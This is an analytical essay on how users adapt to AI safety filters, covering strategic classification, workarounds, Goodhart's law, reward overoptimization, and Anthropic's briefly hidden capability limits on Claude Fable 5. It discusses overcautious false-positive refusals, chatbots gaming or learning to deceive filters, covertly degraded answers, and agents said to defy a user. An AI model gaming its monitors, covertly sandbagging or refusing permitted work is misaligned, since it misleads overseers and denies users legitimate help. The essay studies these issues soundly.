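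People also don't necessarily change the feature with the most weight in the classifier. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models them as changing whichever feature improves their score most per unit of effort. The constructed chemistry filter gave a weight of 5.9 to mentioning a dangerous procedure and 3.6 to having a table. If removing the mention takes four times as much effort as removing the table, the student gains 3.6 per unit of effort from removing the table and only about 1.5 from removing the mention. With a threshold of 90%, either change would get the revision sheet through, so the student removes the table. If thousands of users settle on the same workaround, that is good evidence that the change is easy and often works, but poor evidence that the filter gives that feature the most weight.

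Hardt and colleagues assume that people know the classifier and choose the best response to it. Users of a commercial filter don't know the classifier, and they might not find the best response even with unlimited opportunities to test it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that finding it can be computationally hard, even when the effort of a change is simply the distance between the old features and the new ones. Real users will therefore often change more than they need to, or change the wrong thing. Hardt and colleagues also treat a person's original features as the truth, so no change can alter the correct verdict. This assumption fits a user who rewords the same request, but not one who responds to a block by asking for something safer.

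### Users who want a correct verdict

The standard model assumes that everyone wants to be accepted, whether or not they deserve it. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, point out that people often want the classifier to be right. Someone using a recommendation service, for example, wants it to recognise what they like. If such a person believes that their true label is *ỹ*, they choose the features *x*′ that maximise

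**1**{*h*(*x*′) = *ỹ*} − ½*c*(*x*, *x*′),

where *h* is the classifier and the first term is 1 if its verdict matches the person's belief and 0 if it doesn't. Levanon and Rosenfeld call incentives aligned when some classifier makes no more errors on the changed inputs than the best available classifier makes on the original ones. In that case people's adaptations help the system, or at least do it no harm.

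Harmless and harmful users of a safety filter both want to pass, but passing is the correct verdict only for harmless users. If adapting takes both the same effort, they will behave the same way, and a single retry won't distinguish them. A hobbyist who mistakenly believes a dangerous preparation is safe will also persist just as a harmless user would. Levanon and Rosenfeld tested their methods on synthetic data and on fashion data with simulated responses, so their results don't show how many real users have aligned incentives.

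Harmless users who do adapt pay for the filter's mistakes. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with the social burden, the average of the lowest cost at which each deserving person could get accepted:

*B*₊(*f*) = E[min *c*(*x*, *x*′) | *y* = 1],

where the minimum is over all versions *x*′ that the classifier accepts, and *y* = 1 means that the person deserves acceptance. The measure counts this cost even for people who give up instead of paying it.

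An average burden can look trivial when a few people bear nearly all of it. Suppose each wrongly blocked request takes five minutes to reword. In the earlier example of the pharmacy students, the filter wrongly blocked 500 of about a million harmless requests, so the average burden is 0.15 seconds per request. But it blocked 30% of the students' requests, so their average is a minute and a half per request.

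Milli and colleagues prove that when an institution makes its threshold stricter to gain accuracy against people who game it, the social burden rises, and it rises more for some groups than for others. If rewording takes one group three times as long as another, perhaps because its members are writing in a second language, that group's burden is three times as large at every threshold, and the gap widens as the threshold gets stricter. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a stricter threshold added more to the burden on Black borrowers. Milli and colleagues had to assume how hard it is to raise a score.

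The proof also assumes that looking more deserving always takes more effort. This may not hold for a filter that relies on a proxy, because deleting a table takes seconds and could lower the score more than carefully explaining the request's purpose.

### What a company could learn from adaptation

Adaptation can also show which features affect an outcome rather than only correlate with it. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) imagine a university whose records show that good students tend to have good school grades and arrive on visit day in expensive cars. If the university gives weight to cars, applicants will rent them. Renting a car doesn't make them better students, so the correlation between cars and success weakens, and the university reduces the weight when it next updates its formula.

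Ordinary records may not reveal which features affect an outcome. Suppose that two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal in the records, and that the outcome equals *x*₁ and doesn't depend on *x*₂. A formula that gives *x*₁ a weight of 0.4 and *x*₂ a weight of 0.6 predicts every outcome perfectly, as does any other pair of weights that add up to 1. If people then raise *x*₂ by 5 and leave *x*₁ alone, the formula predicts an increase of 3, but the outcome doesn't change. The error shows that *x*₂ should have had a weight of 0.

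Bechavod and colleagues prove that a learner who keeps retraining on such data will eventually recover the true weights. The result holds if people know the current formula, outcomes depend linearly on the features, and the learner observes the true outcome after each change. The learner can recover the weights only of features that people change, so it sometimes has to put weight on an untested feature to encourage people to change it.

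The changes must also be real. Suppose a request for dosage information is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a nurse. If many people falsely claim to be nurses, the claim will stop predicting whether a request is harmful, and a company could wrongly conclude that the profession itself is irrelevant. By contrast, a user who replaces a table with prose really has changed the layout, without changing how harmful the request is.

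Safety filters mostly fail the requirement about outcomes, because an AI company rarely finds out what people did with an answer, whereas a university eventually finds out how its students do. If a log shows that users got through after removing tables from their requests, the company can't tell from the log alone whether the filter had wrongly blocked harmless tables or had rightly blocked harmful requests and then missed them.

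### Counting retries

Most retries can come from harmless users even if harmful users are more persistent. Suppose a filter has wrongly blocked 500 requests and rightly blocked 95, much as in the earlier example with 100 harmful exchanges per million. If harmless users retry 40% of their blocked requests and harmful users retry 80% of theirs, there are 200 harmless retries and 76 harmful ones, so harmless users account for about 72% of all retries.

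A retry is still some evidence of harm, because a harmful user is twice as likely to retry. The odds that a blocked request was harmless were 500 to 95, or about 5.3 to 1, and the odds for a retried request are half that, about 2.6 to 1. Like precision, the harmless share of retries depends heavily on how common harm is. The table keeps the same retry rates, a false positive rate of 0.05% and a filter that catches 95% of harmful exchanges.

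| Harmful exchanges per million | Harmless retries | Harmful retries | Harmless share of retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | about 8 | 96% |
| 100 | 200 | 76 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 760 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 7,600 | 2.5% |

A company cannot work out these shares from its log alone. In the 100-per-million case, the log contains 595 blocks and 276 retries. The totals would be the same if the split were reversed, with 500 blocks correct and 95 wrong, and harmless users were the persistent ones, but then only 28% of the retries would be harmless. They would also be the same if all 595 blocks were mistakes and 46% of the blocked users tried again. To choose between these possibilities, the company needs more than these counts, such as expert labels for a random sample of the blocked requests.

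The company can learn somewhat more from repeated attempts. If the filter blocks every retry and users carry on at the same rates, the second round of retries contains 80 harmless requests and about 61 harmful ones. The third contains 32 and 49, so only about 40% are harmless. But this assumes that the invented retry rates stay constant and that the company can distinguish users who keep retrying a blocked request from those who happen to have several separate requests blocked. A system that counts flags per account could mistake a pharmacy student who asks 20 different harmless questions, and has several blocked, for a persistent user.

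*RAW* (2026) provides some evidence about real users from logs of chatbot conversations. Its largest group contains 36,410 conversations with GPT-4-Turbo, drawn from a sample weighted towards risky content. The model refused in about 16% of them. After adjustment for other differences between the conversations, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 13.39 percentage points. At that rate, about 800 of the roughly 5,900 refused conversations ended when they would otherwise have continued. The refusals came from the model itself rather than a separate filter, and the figure doesn't separate harmless users from harmful ones.

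A user who abandons a conversation after a refusal may try the same prompt again in a new one. One user in *RAW* submitted the same yes-or-no prompt twice in a month, abandoning the conversation in which the model refused and continuing the one in which it answered. If the refusal came first, the user was retrying. In another group of conversations, 455 of 739 matched pairs of prompts were almost word-for-word the same. Many people evidently retry with little or no rewording, so not every retry should be counted as a workaround.

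### Barcodes on hospital wards

Researchers have been able to study workarounds more closely in workplaces, where they could watch people or ask them what they were doing. A workaround there may show that a rule is wrong, or that a sensible rule takes too much effort to follow. It may also be an evasion of a rule that works.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied a check that many hospitals use to prevent medication errors. A nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug, and a computer raises an alert if they don't match the prescription. Between 2003 and 2006, the researchers watched nurses, interviewed staff at five hospitals, attended meetings and analysed a month of logs from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses overrode the system for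 10.3% of the medications they recorded and 4.2% of the patients.

Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs or wore them on their belts so that they could scan without going to the bedside. This defeats the check that the right patient is getting the drug, but Koppel and colleagues judged none of the workarounds malicious. Staff were dealing with missing or chewed wristbands, failed batteries, and computer carts that didn't fit into rooms. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode sometimes covered it.

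Most of this behaviour exposed a rule that was sensible but burdensome to follow. Checking the patient and the drug makes sense, and over a later year 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to correct what they were about to do. But the dose alerts included a faulty rule that closely resembles a proxy, because it treated the amount in the package as the amount the nurse would give. If a patient needed 4 mg of a drug and the pharmacy had sent a 10 mg syringe, the system raised an overdose alarm, and the nurse had to override it to give the correct dose.

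The logs alone would not have shown this variety. Nurses had to give a reason for each override, which is more than an AI company usually gets from a blocked user. But for 24,620 of the roughly 32,000 medication overrides that the researchers could code, nurses recorded only that the barcode would not scan, without specifying whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. (The categories overlap slightly.) One workaround, giving a drug without scanning it, had 19 possible causes. Koppel and colleagues also caution that the override counts reflect the explanations staff gave, not how often each cause occurred.

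A more recent review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists poor fit with clinical work as one of the problems that undermine these systems.

### Shadow security in an office

Employees do something similar with computer security. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in the United States and Britain. It defines shadow security as the substitutes that security-conscious staff devise when they think they can't follow the official policy.

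Of the 118 employees, 53 said security measures had blocked their main task, and 43 said they had resorted to practices the company did not prescribe. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords because they had too many to remember. Thirteen described people using colleagues' accounts because new ones took so long to set up. One new team member waited about four months for access and received it when he was about to leave.

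These examples mostly show a rule that was burdensome to follow. Personal passwords and accounts serve a clear purpose, and the employees generally accepted it, since 108 of them said they actively protected the company's information. However, their substitutes were still unsafe. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, which would not protect the files if somebody stole the stick before then.

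A closer parallel to a safety filter was a block on incoming files. One employee had learned to get a work document past it by asking the sender to change the file extension. The contents were the same, so the block was evidently based on the extension. The rule was wrong for that document, but it may have been a deliberate safety margin if harmful files often had the original extension.

The company's managers could easily have missed all this. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that organisations may take an absence of complaints as proof that their security works, when staff have quietly found ways round it. Eight of the employees said they had reported concerns and felt ignored. The numbers aren't reliable as rates for the whole workforce, because the employees volunteered in response to a company newsletter, and people with a grievance about security may have been more likely to answer. Others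 may have kept quiet about their worst habits despite being promised anonymity.

### Coded spelling on social media

On social media, people who fear automatic moderation use coded words, often called algospeak, such as "unalived" for "killed" and "seggs" for "sex". In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed creators who said they used algospeak to protect harmless videos from unjust penalties. It helped them avoid the penalties but often made the videos worse. In strategic classification, that loss of quality is part of the cost of adapting to the filter.

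Some of the creators' experiences suggest a faulty rule. One creator of educational videos about sexual assault told interviewers that TikTok removed a video for harassment when the word "harassment" appeared in it as text, but left up videos in which the word was disguised. According to *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs*, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle also disguises sensitive words with symbols and numbers, because TikTok sometimes flags its reports on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. However, the creators rarely compared otherwise identical videos, and TikTok did not confirm their explanations.

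People also use the same disguises to get harmful messages past filters. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes an experiment with 700 coded examples of COVID-19 misinformation and seven language models. With heavier coding, the models detected less of the misinformation but also understood the disguised terms less well. If human readers respond as the models did, people who spread misinformation would face a trade-off much like that of the sex educators. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) documents how users of the gaming platform alter their language to get abusive messages past its moderation. A coded word is therefore weak evidence of whether the person using it has a legitimate complaint.

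Altered captions alone can't show how often creators need to disguise words, because creators respond to moderation as they perceive it, and their perception may be wrong. Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* examined the captions of more than 200,000 videos that retell film plots, from 96 YouTube channels, most of them also prominent on the Chinese platform Douyin. One of the altered captions disguised the Chinese word for "elf", which a moderation system may or may not have flagged.

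Rewire News Group describes a study that gives some reason to doubt that coded spelling works. Researchers at the University of St. Cyril and Methodius in Slovakia took the latest 50 Instagram posts from each of nine sex-education accounts. Posts with ordinary spelling did not get significantly fewer likes and shares than those with coded spelling. This is weak evidence that the disguise is useless, because creators may save it for their riskiest posts, which would otherwise have done worse, and the sample could not include posts that Instagram had already removed.

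### Who is missing from the record

Users who give up leave no workaround to study. In the retry example, the filter blocked 500 harmless users and 95 harmful ones. Of these, 300 harmless users and 19 harmful ones never tried again, so the record of retries omits 60% of the filter's mistakes but only 20% of its correct blocks.

The users who give up may also be those the filter misjudged most badly. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) assumes that a change takes more effort the further a person is from the threshold, so people just short of it adapt and those too far away do nothing. A company that studied only successful rewordings would then see mostly borderline cases, which a small change in the threshold would fix, and miss the harmless requests that the filter scored as dangerous with high confidence.

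Some groups give up more readily than others. Suppose the 500 harmless users are 250 programmers, of whom 70% retry, and 250 patients with health questions, of whom 10% retry. The log contains 175 retries from programmers and 25 from patients, which is still 40% overall. Someone who used retries to measure false positives would conclude that the filter wrongly blocks programmers seven times as often as patients, although it blocked both groups equally often.

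Complaints are likely to be at least as uneven. The security specialists who criticised Claude Fable 5 in the press had professional reputations and journalists who would quote them. Someone who has asked a chatbot for help with their mental health is less likely to publish the conversation, so a company would hear little from such users unless it asked them. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports what some of these users said about refusals. One had been discussing how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot had treated this as a request for medical advice. Users described feeling insulted or watched, and wanted a chance to explain what they meant.

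Blocking a request also removes some of the evidence about whether the block was right. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Similarly, when a filter blocks a question about a toxin, nobody can observe what the user would have done with the answer. A company can have experts read the question, but they, like the filter, can only judge it by how it looks. Requests that pass are poor evidence about the blocked ones, because the filter let them through for looking safer.

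Users' theories about a filter can be wrong even when their complaints are justified. In a post on Google's developer forum, *AI Studio is flagging some data as "high" dangerous for silly reasons*, a user describes giving the Gemini Flash model a file of data about digital collectibles from mixed martial arts, which the system rated as highly dangerous. The user suspected the word "submission", which in this sport means that a fighter has conceded, but added that descriptions of the fights might also be to blame. Either or both could be the cause. The user did not report testing this, for example by sending the same data with that one word replaced, and nobody from Google confirmed a cause.

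Guesses like this can spread without anyone testing them. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that people change their behaviour to suit their beliefs about social media algorithms, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Suppose that a platform removes 2% of videos about crime, regardless of their wording. A creator who always writes "unalived" will see 98% of these videos stay up and may credit the spelling. To learn that the spelling makes no difference, the creator would have to post some videos with the word "killed", but someone who believes that word gets videos removed has a strong reason not to try.

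Users may also suspect a penalty that does not exist. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim, 2026) investigated apparent shadow bans, in which a platform is thought to hide someone's posts without telling them. In the posts examined, a more engaged audience explained the pattern better than suppression did. A notice from a safety filter at least confirms that a block occurred, but many users may blame the same word for it only because they read the same forum post.

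## Specification gaming and Goodhart's law in oversight by classifier

Whether a failure counts as misgeneralization, specification gaming or an effect of Goodhart's law depends on who was optimising and for what. The team that builds a filter adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels on the training examples. A user adjusts a request until the filter lets it through. A company may also train the chatbot itself to write answers that the filter scores as safe.

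### Gaming and misgeneralization

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines gaming by its outcome and gives the example of a robot arm. Researchers wanted the arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised that face. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the reward was a bad description of stacking.

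Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a failure that occurred even though the reward was correctly specified. They trained an agent on a video game in which it earned a reward only by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

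*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by separating what the designers want, the objective they train on, and the objective that best describes what the system does. In specification gaming, the training objective differs from what the designers want, so the system gets incorrect feedback. In misgeneralization, the feedback is correct, but the system's behaviour departs from the training objective because more than one rule fitted the training examples.

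By these definitions, a recurring false positive caused by a proxy is misgeneralization. The filter in the constructed chemistry example blocked harmless timetables even though every label was correct. This can happen even when the proxy fits the training data imperfectly. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents to find a piece of cheese that could be anywhere within a region around the top right corner of a maze. The agents still used the corner as a guide unless that region was quite large.

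If the labels had marked timetables as harmful, the filter would have learned exactly what its developers taught it. Shah and colleagues would group that fault with specification gaming, because the training objective differs from what the developers wanted. But "gaming" is an odd word for it, since a filter that copies a wrong label has not found a loophole. "Misspecification" is clearer, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses it for goals in this sense. That paper also notes that one system can have both faults.

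To tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralization, we need to know what feedback the system received. Shah and colleagues discuss an unclear case in which InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot, gave detailed advice on shoplifting although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. If its training included few harmful questions, it may have misgeneralized from harmless ones, where an informative answer was always right. But OpenAI had told the people labelling answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of the advice, which would make this specification gaming.

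Goal misgeneralization is misgeneralization in which a system skillfully pursues the wrong goal, a condition that a filter doesn't clearly meet. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner. When the partner took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points, so it was still skilled but had the wrong goal. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck because it could no longer navigate well. Langosco and colleagues note that this distinction is hard to draw for systems that learn from labelled examples, as safety filters do. A filter's error can be called misgeneralization without any claim about what the filter is trying to do.

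A filter's misgeneralisation can also become a misspecified objective when somebody optimises against the filter. Krakovna and colleagues mention that a learned reward model may be misspecified because it generalised poorly. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to get low scores from a filter that treats tables as a sign of harm. If the chatbot satisfies this objective by dropping tables, without making its answers any safer, it is gaming the specification.

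### Rewording by harmless and harmful users

Users can also engage in specification gaming, which here means passing a filter's test while defeating its purpose. The company wants the filter to stop dangerous help and let harmless requests through, so someone who disguises a dangerous request and gets an answer is gaming the specification. A student who asks for prose instead of a table, and then gets a harmless answer about blood groups, is not, because the company wanted the filter to allow that answer.

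Both people changed the form of a request until its score fell below the threshold, and the filter can't tell the two cases apart. This doesn't show that the student is gaming the filter, because every case of gaming involves a measure with the same limitation. The Lego reward measured a height, which both stacking and flipping raised. If a measure could distinguish the intended result from the loophole, there would be nothing to gain from using the loophole. The limitation does mean that a company can't count cases of gaming from the filter's scores, for much the same reason that it can't tell harmless retries from harmful ones in a log.

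The definition also concerns results rather than motives, since the robot arm had none. A hobbyist who mistakes a dangerous preparation for a safe one and gets a reworded question past the filter defeats the filter's purpose without meaning to.

Fable 5's launch filter was deliberately broad, so a student who got the giraffe question past it would have broken the letter of the rule without doing anything the rule was ultimately meant to prevent, which is the reverse of gaming. The company might still have a reason to object if the student published the wording and others could use it to ask dangerous questions, because their use would defeat the filter's purpose even though the student's did not.

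### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of Goodhart's law in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can diverge from its target. In their basic model, a regulator cannot observe its real goal, so it measures a proxy and admits everything that scores above a threshold. A safety filter instead blocks everything that scores above a threshold.

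**Regressional.** A high score is partly the result of luck. Suppose a filter's score *S* is the sum of a text's true harm *H* and an independent error *Z*, both normally distributed and centred on zero, where zero stands for the average text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case reduces to

E[*H* | *S* = *s*] = *s* × Var(*H*) / (Var(*H*) + Var(*Z*)).

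If harm and error have equal variance, a text's expected harm is half its score, and error accounts for the other half. A text with a score of 3 therefore has an expected harm of 1.5. If both variances are 1, the harm of texts scoring 3 varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.71. If the designers want to block only texts with a harm above 2, about 76% of texts scoring 3 are false positives.

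*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form to correct for, because Bayes' rule shows how. Here the team would halve every score. That makes the scores more accurate but leaves the texts in the same order, so a threshold of 1.5 on the new scale blocks exactly the same texts as a threshold of 3 on the old one, including the false positives. To reduce those, the team has to reduce the error itself. If the error had a quarter of the variance of harm, a score of 3 would imply an expected harm of 2.4 instead of 1.5.

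In this version, a higher score still means more harm on average, but the outcome can be much worse if the errors are not normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest values. In a filter, the texts with the most extreme scores would then be less harmful than those scoring slightly lower, and a team that checked only its most confident flags would be looking mainly at unusually large errors. The prompt-injection detector PIGuard makes some errors of this kind, since it gave its maximum score to the message "Password updated.", but one example can't show how thick the tail is.

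The calculation also assumes that the error is independent of harm. A proxy such as a table violates that assumption, because tables and harm were correlated in the training data. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that does not assume independence.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Suppose that among chatbot answers of 50 to 500 words, the longer ones tend to contain more practical detail, so length is a fair sign of danger. A filter that extends this trend to a harmless, uploaded 60,000-word thesis will give it an extreme score. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two possible reasons. The classifier may have learned too simple a curve from a limited range, or length may relate to danger differently in theses than in chatbot answers. Adding longer chatbot answers to the training set might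 fix the first problem, but only examples of uploaded documents would fix the second.

In the **causal** form of Goodhart's law, changing the proxy does not necessarily change the goal. Suppose the company sees that its filter keeps flagging tables and instructs the chatbot to write in prose. The filter then flags fewer answers, but a dangerous procedure is just as dangerous in a paragraph. In the constructed example, a harmful answer that the filter blocked as a table would get through if written as prose. The instruction would get rid of correct blocks along with false positives, and a company whose target was fewer complaints might count this as progress.

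**Adversarial.** Other people may have goals of their own. Someone with a harmful purpose can change the feature that the filter measures and keep the harmful part of the request, after which a low score is worse evidence that a request is safe. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "cobra effects", named after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Here the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. In their notation the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure,

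*G*(new) = *G*(old) + *M*.

A company sets up the same incentive if it rewards its chatbot during training for low filter scores.

Goodhart's law and specification gaming overlap but are not the same. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) treats incentive problems as instances of the law. A harmful user who disguises a request is an example of both. Regressional false positives involve no gaming, since they occur even when no user knows that the filter exists, and they fall under Goodhart's law only in the broad sense that Manheim and Garrabrant adopt.

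### Optimising against a learned score

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when optimisation against an imperfect score continues for too long. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this model's choices between pairs of answers, and then optimised a GPT-3 language model against these proxies.

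They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights so that it writes higher-scoring answers. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score *R* against a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. They found that

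*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constant *α* sets the early gain and *β* the later loss. With the invented values *α* = 2 and *β* = 0.5, best-of-*n* does best at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) = 2. Since the KL divergence for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, this means choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among more makes the chosen answer worse on average, and at *d* = 4, or about 24 million answers, the gain has fallen to zero.

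The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller *β*, so they withstood more optimisation before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Regressional error of the kind in the worked example could not have caused it, because the gold score would then have kept rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. They did not expect the adversarial form to appear, since their 2022 models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose. The same cannot safely be assumed of the models that companies train now.

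*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, although a simple quadratic in *d* did about as well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known proxy does not always solve the problem.

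Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*).

The smaller of *K* and ln *M* sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, more optimisation achieves nothing because there is too little data to support it. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as the experiments did, raises √(ln *M*) by about 40%.

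The formula fitted the measured peaks very well. For the smallest proxy, with 600 million parameters, it explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain ln *M* explained 99.0%, so that result alone gives little reason to prefer the square root. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the larger proxies. As in the 2022 study, a reward model supplied the labels, so labels from people might give different results.

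This theory also qualifies the earlier picture of a rise and fall. Aouad and colleagues prove that with a suitable set of comparisons and a proxy that makes the best possible use of them, the true gain levels off and need not collapse. A fall therefore indicates a problem with the proxy beyond a shortage of data. They also cite work, including a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, that reduced the damage by lowering uncertain scores or combining several reward models. But they report that Marklund and colleagues showed in 2026 that when an agent chooses among a very large number of outcomes, the result can be catastrophic with high probability.

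A filter that only blocks requests puts very little optimisation pressure on a chatbot's answers. If it blocks a share *f* of answers, the distribution of the rest has a KL divergence of −ln(1 − *f*) from the original. For the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newer filter, that is 0.0005, compared with 5.9 for choosing the best of 1,000 answers. The over-optimisation curves are therefore almost irrelevant to ordinary blocking. They become relevant if a company generates many answers and shows the one with the lowest harm score, or uses that score as a training signal. Training a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor, because the model may learn to deceive it, as Shah and colleagues warn about tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.

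Fresh labels can help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds and training a new reward model for each raises the final gold score by *βd* ln *k*. This assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up, which they did not test. New rounds also leave *α* unchanged in their formula, so the part of the error that comes from ordinary noise remains.

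### Hidden and visible safeguards

Users can optimise against a filter only if they can find out its decisions, so a company could try to protect the filter by hiding them. Anthropic briefly did this with Claude Fable 5.

Claude Fable 5's system card, published with the model on 9 June 2026, described safeguards against "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which gives the design of specialised AI chips as one example. According to an excerpt in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Unlike the biology and cybersecurity filters, these safeguards kept a flagged request on Fable 5 and made its help less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude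 Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic reversed the decision the day after launch. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic updated the system card to match on 11 June. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company kept the restriction but stopped concealing it.

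Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. The company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives", so it chose concealment. It now called that choice "the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson told Goldman that users might experience more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

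The argument makes sense as a response to adversarial Goodhart. A prober learns from each visible notice whether a particular wording worked, and after enough attempts may find a gap close to the boundary. The company can close such gaps by moving the boundary outwards, but it will then block more harmless requests. If probers get no clear signal, the company needs less of that extra margin. Anthropic published no false positive rate for either version, so the size of the reduction in false positives is unknown. It had also accepted visible notices for biology and cybersecurity, so it evidently thought a filter could be useful without being hidden.

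Critics objected first that the policy was deceptive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning work without telling the user. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, was appalled that he could lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Engadget reports that researchers worried that they had paid for a model that had not done what they expected.

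Another objection to hiding a filter is that users cannot report its false positives or reword the requests it wrongly flagged. The test with 120 exam questions worked because a block produced an error message. With the hidden safeguards, a tester would have had to judge whether each answer was worse than it should have been. At 0.03% of traffic, the safeguards would affect 300 requests in a million. Whether 10 or 290 of those were harmless, users would have noticed only some disappointing answers, and they might have wrongly blamed the safeguards for others. The claim of very few false positives may have been true, but nobody outside the company could have checked it.

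This seems to me-independent of motive—a stronger reason for visibility than for dropping the restriction.

 

Several critics objected to the restriction itself, so a visible notice does not resolve their objection. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Willison welcomed the end of the concealment but thought dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better.

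### An untested conjecture about agents

A filter might also affect the behaviour of the AI model it guards. Simeon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2026), proposed this in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* in November 2026, after AI agents had, by his account, defied his cofounder. He blames safeguards against misuse, arguing that training a model to resist every attempt to extract forbidden help makes it behave as if paranoid whenever a task comes near a forbidden subject.

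Most of Campos's argument concerns safeguards that developers train into the model. He extends it to separate filters only as a "weakly held belief". A triggered filter can end an agent's run, and he suggests that this threat alone may distort what agents do. He reports no experiment on either claim.

Blocking an answer does not change a model's weights, so the part about filters needs another explanation of how a filter could affect later behaviour. Developers might train agents in an environment where the filter cuts off some runs, and training would then favour whatever avoids the cut-off. Or an agent might read about the filter and act on what it learns. Campos does not show that either happened in the incident.

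He does propose useful tests. One would give agents tasks ranging from near cybersecurity to far from it, and measure whether misbehaviour increases with closeness. He predicts a steep rise, but that would not implicate filters, because safeguards inside the model could also cause it. Another test would combine models that have weaker or stronger built-in safeguards with filters ranging from none to very strict. If the same model misbehaved more under stricter filters, the conjecture about filters would have its first real support.

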